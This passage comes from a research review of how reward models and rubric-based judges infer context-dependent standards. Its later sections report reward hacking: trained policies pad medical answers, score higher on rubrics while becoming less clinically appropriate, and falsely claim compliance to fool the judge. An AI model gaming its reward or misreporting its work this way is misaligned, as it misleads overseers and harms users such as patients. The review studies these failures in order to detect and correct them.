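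GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrote the data. From about 42,000 prompts with no single correct answer, it wrote pairs of criteria and pairs of responses, under instructions to avoid criteria that were direct opposites. It then reviewed its proposals, with a warning that most would be invalid, and kept about 32,000. For each remaining criterion, it wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that had to imply the criterion without stating it. Another round of filtering left 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers checked 100 comparisons of each kind without seeing the labels.

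| | No context | Criterion stated | Situation described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model, fine-tuned | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| The researchers' own check | – | 97% | 95% |

The last two columns cover the same kind of prompts and responses. A criterion states the standard almost outright, but a model given only a scenario must first infer what someone in that situation would want. This inference is a small instance of the context-to-standard mapping. GPT-4 Turbo scored 15 points lower with scenarios than with criteria, and Llama scored 11 points lower. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's drop may come from the scoring, because it gave whole-number marks and the researchers broke ties at random. They computed Llama's marks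 as weighted averages, which seldom tie.

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap. After training on about 34,000 comparisons, about 20,000 of them from the new dataset, the Mistral model scored only 2 points lower when given a scenario instead of the criterion. The same training raised the score of a reward model with 2 billion parameters from 65.5% to 90.9% on scenarios. The mapping from scenario to criterion may therefore be easy to learn once the training data covers it.

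That conclusion is less secure because GPT-4 Turbo was given the criterion and had to hint at it when writing each scenario. The pizza scenario describes a student in a nutrition class who wants an argument "backed by credible nutritional information and historical context", which comes close to restating the criterion. A frightened patient who pastes in a line from a pathology report gives no such hint. On another team's benchmark, where the context was a system prompt, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%, still far below 96%.

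Synthetic data also can't show how often each context applies to a prompt, because whoever builds the dataset decides that. Here both contexts came up equally often, and the model was always given the one that applied. The results therefore bear on the first sum in the bound but hardly on the second. The filters also removed items for which GPT-4 Turbo's judgments gave no clear winner, which are common among real questions. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the data is mostly in English, covers only single exchanges, and may not match what real users prefer.

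The mapping would take less data to learn if the standards for different contexts had something in common. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue from work on robots that these standards often do. A robot should keep its distance from a hot stove but may pass over a cold one. The context changes how much distance from the stove matters, but the user values safety over speed in both cases. In the paper's method, people first judge in which of two situations the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The method uses these judgments to learn how context rescales that feature, and only then learns how the person trades features off against each other.

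In simulation, this method matched rival methods' accuracy with a tenth of the preference comparisons. The simulated users' preferences had exactly the two-part structure the method assumes, which helped it. A study with 12 people gave weaker evidence that real users can teach a robot this way. The biopsy question may have a similar structure, since doctors and patients both want accuracy and differ mainly in how much technical detail helps them. But someone has to list the features first, which is easy for a robot at a table with a stove and a laptop on it and much harder for a medical explanation.

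### Context that fails to change the score

Adding context helps only if the scores change with it. Pitis and colleagues tested this by adding contrary instructions to two existing sets of comparisons. One instruction described a nonsense game and called for random ratings, so a model that followed it would agree with the original preferences half the time. The other called for bad examples and high ratings for poor responses, so agreement should have dropped far below half.

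Many models' choices changed little. On one of the two sets, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct agreed with the original preferences 88.3% of the time without any instruction, and 86.5% of the time when told to rate poor responses highly. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 30.9%, but reversing all its usual choices would have lowered it to about 15%. The fine-tuned Mistral model's agreement fell to 29.3% on that set, but was still 51.8% on the other, which is made up of human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. Few users would give such instructions, and a model that fails on them might still handle "the reader is a doctor" well. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

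In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more natural test on newer models. They built user profiles by combining 18 sets of values, drawn from respondents to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and wordy or concise. Six models (four general language models acting as judges and two trained reward models) then had to pick the response that suited a given user. The best model was right 42% of the time with no information about the user (guessing would give 50%) and about 75% of the time with the full profile, which contained around 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%.

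The 99% is partly a result of how the data was selected, because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when it saw the relevant statements alone. The fall to 75% is still evidence that the models couldn't reliably pick out the relevant statements, since the full profile includes them. When a user's values favoured one response and their taste in style favoured the other, the models tended to go by style. A chatbot with access to a long patient record might have the same difficulty if one line in it mentions that the patient is a retired pathologist.

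### Context that the prompt leaves out

Even an anonymous prompt usually shows what kind of task it is, and that alone narrows the standard for a good response. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *RMB* that people want a summary to be concise but don't necessarily want that from creative writing. A request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while one about self-harm also calls for compassion. *RMB* tests reward models on more than 3,000 real prompts, sorted into 49 such scenarios.

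Models that did well on some scenarios did badly on others. In one version of the test, a model had to rank the best response above all the others in a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for 70.5% of the lists about helpfulness, the highest share of any model, but for only 51.8% of those about harmful requests. GPT-4o did it for 63.9% of the helpfulness lists and 68.2% of the harmful-request lists. These models are old now, and the labels were imperfect. GPT-4 chose the criteria for each prompt and graded the responses against them. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with human annotators 75% to 78% of the time.

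The wording of a prompt gives less information about who is asking. For 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 read the prompt and both responses and guess the missing context. Adding this guess raised the fine-tuned Mistral model's agreement with the human votes from 77.2% to 78.1%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 72.0% to 77.1%. When GPT-4 was also shown which response had won before it wrote the context, agreement rose to 90.9% and 85.8%. These last figures overstate the value of true context, because a context written with knowledge of the winner can give the winner away. Still, the guesses captured only part of the possible gain, and only a small part for the Mistral model.

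When the prompt doesn't settle the context, a model still applies a default. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares how language models make judgements in different settings, such as a school or Reddit, and finds that a neutral prompt is not a context-free baseline. The neutral prompt drew more hedging than any other setting, and formal, essay-like reasoning closer to what the models produced for a school. The effect on the models' measured traits was mostly small, with a median of 0.3 percentage points. For the biopsy question, though, the default serves as $\hat p$ in the bound. It reflects the training data, and nothing ensures that it matches the real share of doctors among the people who ask.

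### Learning the standard from earlier choices

A user's earlier choices can supply information that the current prompt lacks. Pitis and colleagues made up five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. They then showed GPT-4 Turbo between 2 and 32 of a user's choices, asked it to infer a written profile, and gave that profile to the fine-tuned Mistral model. Averaged over the five users, the Mistral model predicted 52.8% of choices correctly without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from 2 choices, 69.6% with one from 8, and 76.2% with one from 32. With the true profile it reached 80.3%, so the profile inferred from 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profile did.

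The benefit was greatest for users whose tastes ran against the model's default. Accuracy for one of them rose from 31.3% to 55.5% after 2 choices and 76.4% after 32. Another gained only 7 points from 32 choices. Real users' profiles would probably be harder to infer, because the researchers picked these five from a pool of 20 for giving stable choices and differing from each other, and the model that inferred the profiles had also acted them out. Even with the true profile, accuracy was well below the 96.2% that the same model reached with scenarios, which each fit a single prompt, whereas a profile has to cover them all.

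A simpler approach skips the profile and puts the earlier choices straight into the reward model's input, with each response labeled "chosen" or "rejected". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, checked whether models trained this way learn from the labels. They swapped the labels in the examples so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

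On one dataset, including the examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked before. They tested only simulated users and models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Larger models may do better.

Their remedy is to write the examples into a small set of the model's weights, separately for each user. Let $k^+$ and $k^-$ be the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected responses in one example, and let $v$ be a direction that the model associates with high reward. Each example changes the weights $W$ by a step of size $\eta$:

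$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

Responses that resemble the chosen one then score higher, and those that resemble the rejected one score lower. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the step, so the model cannot treat both versions alike. With this method, 78% of the correct predictions changed after a swap. Accuracy on new comparisons rose to about 75% on the dataset where the simpler approach had reached 53%, and to between 61% and 65% on two others.

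Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that the difficulty goes deeper. They claim that bare choices, given as examples, cannot in general reveal the reward of a person unlike those in the training data. Their proof assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a vector of weights $\theta$, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes a very simple network, a single layer of linear attention. For each example, let $\tilde\phi$ be the difference in features between the two responses, and let $z$ be +1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. The network averages $z\tilde\phi$ over the examples and multiplies the result by a matrix that training has fixed. As the number of examples grows, the average approaches

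$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh\!\big(\tfrac12\,\tilde\phi^\top\theta\big)\,\tilde\phi\big]$$

The function tanh levels off at 1, so making an already strong preference stronger barely changes the average. Suppose the features are detail and plainness, and the answers in each pair differ by one unit up or down on each, at random. A reader with mild preferences, who gives detail a weight of 0.4 and plainness 0.1, produces an average of (0.197, 0.048), close to the true ratio of 4 to 1. A reader with weights of 4 and 1 produces (0.946, 0.041), a ratio of about 23 to 1. A matrix that recovered both readers' weights would have to turn averages with different directions into weights with the same direction. The only matrices that do this give every reader weights in the ratio 4 to 1, so they are wrong for readers with any other ratio.

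This limit comes from the network, since ordinary logistic regression would recover the weights of 4 and 1 given enough of the second reader's choices. Sun and colleagues describe the obstacle as fundamental even for expressive transformers, but their proof covers only the single layer. For larger networks they offer experimental evidence. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated people, and it correctly predicted 92.5% of choices by new people similar to those in training but only 69.4% of choices by people who were different.

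They propose to record how long people take to choose as well. In a standard model from psychology, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference $d$, plus noise, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. People then choose faster when they care more. If $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the average choice and $\mathbb{E}[t]$ the average time,

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

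When $d$ is 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, in the model's units. When $d$ is 4, they are 0.96 and 0.12. The average choice only roughly doubles, but half the ratio of average choice to average time equals $d$ in both cases.

With response times, GPT-2's accuracy for unfamiliar simulated people rose to 87.5%, while its accuracy for familiar ones fell by 2 points. In data from 42 real people choosing between foods, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model saw 16 examples. The formula requires averages, which in the theory are taken over several people who share the same reward. Sun and colleagues admit that response times may be hard to collect. If someone were comparing two long answers about a biopsy, their response time would also depend on how fast they read.

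Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, keep to bare choices and change what the reward model learns to output. Given some example preferences, their model produces two numbers for each response: a utility $u$, which plays the part of the usual reward, and a confidence $s$. For responses A and B, these define a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over possible values of the probability that A is preferred. Its mean $\mu$ and concentration $\tau$ are

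$$\mu = \sigma(u_A - u_B), \qquad \tau = \log(1 + e^{s_A}) + \log(1 + e^{s_B}) + 1$$

The mean is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, and a higher $\tau$ packs the distribution more tightly around it. Training favours distributions that make the recorded choice likely, and penalises them for straying from a uniform distribution, which expresses no opinion. The penalty has weight $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples, so the model may become more confident as it sees more of them. If the network could set its outputs freely for each comparison, the best mean would be

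$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

Hong and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives a ceiling of 91.7% with one example and 99.4% with 16. The plain Bradley-Terry model has no such ceiling.

The resulting model followed its examples far more closely than the models Wang and colleagues tested. When every example favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, it preferred such responses in up to 89% of new comparisons. Hong and colleagues also tried reversing only a fraction of the examples, and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference in the same fraction of new cases. The two fractions differed by an average of 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and 7.6 with 64.

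The penalty seems to account for most of this. In a similar test with 32 examples, the full method was off by 10 points on average, compared with 25 without the penalty and 26 for a plain Bradley-Terry model trained with examples. The Bradley-Terry result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that putting examples into the input does little by itself. However, Hong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the standards they tested were often simple reversals, such as preferring harmful responses to harmless ones, which are less subtle than the difference between what a doctor and a patient want from a biopsy explanation.

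Learning from examples can also be less accurate when the usual standard would have been enough. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, the new method scored 60.5% with one example and needed 64 examples to reach 70.8%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% with none, so it would probably serve a patient asking a first question better.

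## Writing the standard out before scoring

When a reward model turns a prompt and a response into one number, nobody can see which standard it applied. Many recent systems first write the standard out as a rubric, a list of criteria for judging responses to one prompt. If inferring the standard is the hard part of scoring, doing it as a separate step, in words people can check, should improve the scores.

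The procedure has two steps. One language model reads the prompt and writes the criteria. Another model, the judge, then decides how well a response meets each criterion, and a fixed rule combines its verdicts into one reward. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) prints the instructions for its rubric writer. Each criterion must concern what this particular user asked, test a single thing, and have a clear boundary between passing and failing, which rules out vague words such as "good". The usual rule for combining verdicts is a weighted average, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives as

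$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. The criteria and weights depend on $x$, so the result is still a prompt-conditioned reward.

Suppose a patient asks what "ductal carcinoma in situ, intermediate grade" means and wants the answer in under 200 words. A short rubric might contain two strict requirements and three qualities that come in degrees. The marks here are for a 260-word version of the technical answer A and a 150-word version of the plain answer B:

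| Criterion | Type | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has fewer than 200 words | Hard rule | 0 | 1 |
| Says that the abnormal cells are in a milk duct and have not spread into the surrounding tissue | Hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| Uses words that a person without medical training would know | Principle | 20 | 90 |
| Is calm without promising an outcome | Principle | 50 | 80 |
| Helps the patient prepare for the next appointment | Principle | 40 | 70 |

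For a doctor, the rubric should reward detail about grading and receptor tests instead of everyday words. If the prompt doesn't say who is asking, the rubric writer has to guess, and an ordinary reward model's score depends on a guess too. The rubric adds no information about the user, but it makes the guess visible, so a hospital could correct it.

### Deriving the criteria from the task alone

Many rubric writers learn by comparing a preferred response with a rejected one. They tend to leave out requirements that both responses meet or both break, even though those requirements may matter for the next response. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a system whose rubric writer is given only the prompt. The writer first reasons about what the user wants to receive, which requirements are explicit and how binding they are, what a competent reader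 would take for granted, and how a response could look relevant but still fail. Then it writes the criteria, about five on average. It is instructed to keep a criterion only if good responses of quite different kinds could meet it.

The writer labels each criterion as a hard rule, which an acceptable response must not break, or as a principle, which a response can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. The judge looks at one response at a time. It marks hard rules 0 or 1 and principles from 0 to 100. For a criterion that a program can settle, such as a word limit, it writes and runs a few lines of Python. If $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets and $\bar m$ is its average mark on the principles, the reward is

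$$r(x,y) = h + \frac{\bar m}{101}$$

The principles together can never add a full point, so a response that meets more hard rules always scores higher. In the biopsy example, B gets $2 + 80/101 = 2.79$ and A gets $1 + 36.7/101 = 1.36$. Full marks on every principle would only raise A to 1.99. The honesty-first scale described earlier works the same way. But all hard rules count equally, so running over the word limit lowers the score as much as misstating the diagnosis.

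Liu and Wang trained a rubric writer and a judge, each with 4 billion parameters, to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. For about 41,000 comparisons from existing datasets, the stronger model wrote a rubric from the prompt and judged the two responses separately, without knowing which one people had preferred. Liu and Wang kept the 73% of cases in which the preferred response scored higher. The preferences therefore determined which examples the small models learned from, but not the wording of any rubric.

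ReVeR, the trained system, averaged 68.1% across 11 tests of whether a judge picks the response labelled as better. The same small model averaged 57.0% without this training, and Rubric-ARM, a rival rubric system twice the size, averaged 66.3%. ReVeR's lead was clearest on prompts with explicit instructions. Reasoning models eight times its size did better on several tests of chat, knowledge and reasoning.

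Liu and Wang also compared the rubrics with ones experts wrote for the same prompts. ReVeR's rubrics were closer to the experts' than the alternatives were, but they recovered only 31% of the experts' criteria for chat prompts and 47% for prompts that test instruction following. Two experts might not agree perfectly either, so some of the shortfall may be harmless.

The researchers then trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to the preferred response. The share of expert criteria it recovered fell to 27% and 39%, yet its accuracy on the same prompts hardly changed (52.7% to 52.3% for chat, and 61.0% to 62.1% for instruction following). The retrained writer used more principles, because graded marks rarely tie, and it dropped explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Accuracy on given pairs of responses is therefore weak evidence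 that a system has found the right standard.

### Do rubrics make judges more accurate?

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, report larger gains. GPT-5 wrote their rubrics from the prompts alone. To test accuracy, they gave equal weight to a response's rubric score, an overall mark, and the share it met of any constraints a program could check. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 66.3% to 78.1% and a newer one's from 80.0% to 85.1%. The first model's largest gain, 19 points, was on prompts with precise instructions, where the program checks probably accounted for much of the gain. Used as a training reward, the same combination improved all four language models tested, by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks.

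The choice of rubric writer can also matter. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, argue that a model writing as one generic evaluator overlooks whole dimensions of quality. One prompt was a request for the investment strategies and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The generic rubric gave credit for listing all the companies. When the model wrote criteria in five roles, including a user, an expert in the field and an educator, the rubric gave credit for admitting that the task was impractical and proposing a narrower one. On RewardBench 2, the five-role rubrics raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 64.4% to 74.5%. However, five roles also produce more criteria than one, and the comparison did not include a judge without a rubric.

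More criteria don't always help. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, randomly deleted a few criteria from the rubrics in a training set and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy fell from 95.65% by at most 0.42 points. Their own system writes shorter rubrics and does well on three benchmarks, but its rubric writer sees both responses, so its success is little evidence of whether a model can learn a standard from the prompt.

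Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, made the most direct comparison, by testing the same judges with and without rubrics that a model had generated from the prompt:

| Judge | Rubric writer | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.0% | 82.7% |
| Rubric-ARM | none | 62.0% | 85.5% |
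| Rubric-ARM | Rubric-ARM | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.7% | 88.0% |

Qwen3-8B lost 6 points on RewardBench 2 when it used its own rubrics. A stronger rubric writer prevented the loss but barely raised the average. With DeepSeek's rubrics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 41.1% on prompts with precise instructions but fell from 69.6% to 53.4% on prompts about safety. ReVeR and Weng and colleagues' system also did best on prompts with explicit instructions. These prompts already contain much of the standard, so there is less to infer.

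Yue and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to classify 200 of Qwen3-8B's failures from each RewardBench 2 domain by cause. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2%, and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid for another 24.1%. They attribute these problems to writing the rubric before seeing any responses, when it is hard to foresee what will distinguish a good response from a bad one. The percentages rely on a model's classifications, and nobody checked how many of the failures a better rubric would have prevented.

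Qwen3-8B was right more often without its rubric, which could also mean that it was applying a better standard than the one it wrote down. A person can similarly recognise a kind letter without being able to list what makes it kind. If so, part of the drop in accuracy came from putting the standard into words, and models may infer standards better than their rubrics suggest.

### Training on rubric scores

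Flaws in a rubric matter more once a policy trains on it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, rewarding each answer with a weighted sum of the verdicts from that prompt's rubric. The researchers then scored the model in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Rubric coverage was its score on criteria specific to each conversation, like those it had trained on. Appropriateness was its score on criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

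Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the clinicians' two criteria for that case. A language model, not a clinician, applied both sets of criteria. But when judges from two model families compared medical answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

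The weighted sum encourages this behaviour. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Each criterion adds a fixed amount however hard it is to meet, so a policy can make up for a missed diagnosis by meeting many easy criteria.

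The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets everything in it. Let $I_k$ be the criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde w_k$ be the total weight of the group:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Suppose a biopsy rubric has a total weight of 10, and one group contains two criteria of weight 1: saying that the cells have not spread, and naming the type of specialist to see. The policy always names the specialist but says that the cells have not spread only 20% of the time. Under the weighted sum, each criterion is worth 0.1. Under the grouped rule, if the two are independent, always naming the specialist instead of never naming one is worth only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Always saying that the cells have not spread,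 instead of never saying so, is worth 0.2, so the criterion that the policy usually misses now has the larger effect on the reward.

The researchers trained several versions of the model to isolate the cause:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
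| Same criteria, with one overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness with the criteria unchanged, so the combining rule caused at least part of the loss. Limiting the length had little effect. Even the best remedy left appropriateness well below its level before training, perhaps because the group scores are still added together, and a policy can offset a failure in one group with success in another. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing.

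*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a similar reversal to incomplete rubrics. In a medical experiment with a strong judge during training, evaluators using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while evaluators of the same class working without rubrics preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both explanations could be right. A fuller rubric would penalise an answer that buries its main advice, but under a weighted sum the policy could still offset the penalty by meeting easier criteria.

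### Which failures are mapping errors?

A rubric with the wrong criteria is a clear mapping error. If the rubric for a patient gives credit for detail about receptor tests, the system has applied a doctor's standard. Omitting a criterion is also a mapping error, because an evaluator can't apply a criterion that its rubric lacks, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out. If that paper is right that the difficulty is in ranking candidate criteria, not in thinking of them, models can often produce the criterion that matters but fail to recognise its importance.

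Misapplying a correct criterion is a different kind of error. One prompt in Liu and Wang's tests required the letter p at least 15 times, and ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both generated practically the same correct rule from it. One response had 16 p's and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and chose the right response in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge relied on reading and chose the wrong one every time.

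A policy can exploit errors in the mapping from prompt to rubric or errors by the judge. If it learns to bury the diagnosis under pages of advice because no criterion forbids it, training has made the consequences of a mapping error worse. The judge is at fault when an answer deceives it about a criterion that is in the rubric. Liu and Wang saw this kind of deception after training a model on Rubric-ARM's verdicts. Of the model's 541 answers on a test of checkable instructions, 56 explicitly claimed to have complied, compared with 1 before training, while actual compliance fell. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such self-praise among the common exploits, along with flattery and padding, and studies them by planting biases in the judge.

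Rechecking the verdicts with a stronger judge can help detect answers that the training judge wrongly passes. *Rubric Dropout* tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger one rejects. In a similar check of the medical experiment with the weighted sum, such disagreements occurred on about a quarter of the clinicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterwards. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but the rise suggests that the policy learned to write answers that only appeared to meet the criteria.

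The weighted sum is harder to classify. A list of criteria doesn't rank responses until some rule combines the verdicts, and different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total. If "the standard" means the final ranking, a bad combining rule gives the prompt the wrong standard. This can happen even when the system reads the context correctly. It could identify the asker with certainty as a frightened patient, write the right criteria, and still reward an answer that never says the cells have not spread.

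### A few general criteria

If every prompt really needed its own standard, one short list of criteria for all prompts should work badly. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, found that such a list can work well. For each of a small number of human preferences, a model wrote criteria to explain the choice and revised them until a judge using them picked the preferred response. The researchers then selected a varied subset. They represented each criterion as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, put these lists in the columns of a matrix $E$, and chose the set $R$ of criteria to make this quantity large:

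$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\Big)$$

With the paper's setting of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and columns of length 1, a single criterion gives 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the total at 0.80, and adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 1.10. New criteria stopped adding anything useful after 70 preferences. The final list of about 60 criteria under five headings raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 74.4% to 80.9%. Its starting accuracy was much higher than in Yue and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Although the list came from general conversations, it also helped a larger Qwen judge on RM-Bench's maths and code questions, by 2 to 3 points compared with nearly 7 for chat. It made little difference on one of the two kinds of safety question.

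A general list of criteria may succeed because the judge adapts it to each prompt. The criterion "clear to its reader" favours A when a doctor asks and B when a patient asks, although its wording stays the same. In that case, the judge works out internally which standard fits the context, where nobody can inspect the process, and the written list is only a reminder of what to consider.

That adaptation has limits. Yue and colleagues produced one reusable guide for each type of task, using 100 examples with known answers. The guides raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%, far higher than any of the prompt-specific rubrics did. Part of the advantage must come from the examples, which showed how the benchmark labels answers. A guide could do serious harm when used on the wrong type of task. The one for RewardBench 2's "focus" questions lowered accuracy on its factual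 questions by about 11 points. A single guide for a mixture of tasks didn't help the smaller judges, and on a test built from HealthBench only DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained much.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that the mapping is the real difficulty. Choosing the wrong standard for a type of task hurts results substantially, and the best rubric writers still miss most of what experts would include for a chat prompt. But 100 examples can teach much of the difference between types of task. Benchmarks that pair each question with one preferred answer also can't test whether a judge would change its preference when the person asking changes. The medical experiment is the strongest evidence against the claim. With the criteria fixed, the way training combined them changed appropriateness by 9 points or more, and reading the prompt better would not have fixed that problem.

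## Conflict between standards within one prompt

A rule for combining criteria matters most when one prompt calls for conflicting standards. Suppose a patient writes, "Tell me exactly what this biopsy result means, but please be gentle, because I'm frightened." Her prompt makes clear who is asking and what she wants, so a prompt-conditioned reward can treat her differently from a doctor. But it can't separate honesty from gentleness, because both standards apply to the same prompt $x$.

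Critics use "conflict" for several problems. Meeting one criterion better can mean meeting another worse, people can disagree about the same responses, two responses may have no ranking, and some goals apply to many responses taken together. A reply to the critics that resolves one of these problems may not resolve another.

### Criteria that trade off

Suppose the patient could get an answer that is accurate but harsh, or one that is kind but vague. Out of 10, the harsh answer scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for kindness, and the vague answer scores the reverse. With equal weights, both average 5, which illustrates the objection that a total doesn't show the scores behind it.

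Whether this matters depends on what people use the number for. If the weights are right and will never change, people can choose between answers by their totals alone, without knowing how each total was reached. The answer with the higher total is better, and if the totals are equal, either answer will do.

Changing the weights does require the separate scores. If a hospital decides that accuracy should count for 70%, the harsh answer scores $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.2$ and the vague one 3.8, which can't be calculated from the two equal-weight totals of 5. Explaining a choice and deciding when to ask the user also require the separate scores. If two answers tie because one is accurate and the other is kind, it makes sense to ask the patient which she wants more, but the question would waste her time if both answers scored 5 on everything. Vamplew and colleagues also suggest letting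 a person choose among policies that their agent would work out in advance for many trade-offs.

Defenders can reply that a developer can train on the total and still record the separate scores. This takes little extra effort and makes explanations and well-timed questions possible. A commenter on the post by Vamplew and colleagues asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into channels. For a chatbot that writes one answer, most of the benefits come from keeping records, but changing the weights still requires training a new policy.

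A different reply is to look for a better scalar. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, start from the same complaint, that a points total gives the same reward to different patterns of verdicts. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of exam marking. It assumes that each response has a single hidden quality $z$, and that each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. The probability of passing is $\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts together:

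$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \sum_j \Big[ G_j \log \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big) + (1-G_j)\log\big(1-\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))\big)\Big] - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}$$

Here $G_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the last term is a prior that quality is near zero. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. It keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy trains.

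Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth one point each, with difficulties 0 and 2, and every $a_j$ and $\sigma_z$ equals 1. An answer that meets only the easier criterion gets a reward of 0.43, while one that meets only the harder criterion gets 0.62. A points total would give both answers 1.

Averaged across four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the new reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the points total. With two other models, the results were about level (0.2 points lower and 0.1 higher). Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance. They also measured success by the share of criteria met, which is itself a total. The gains are therefore evidence that the new reward is easier to learn from, but they don't show that it settles trade-offs better.

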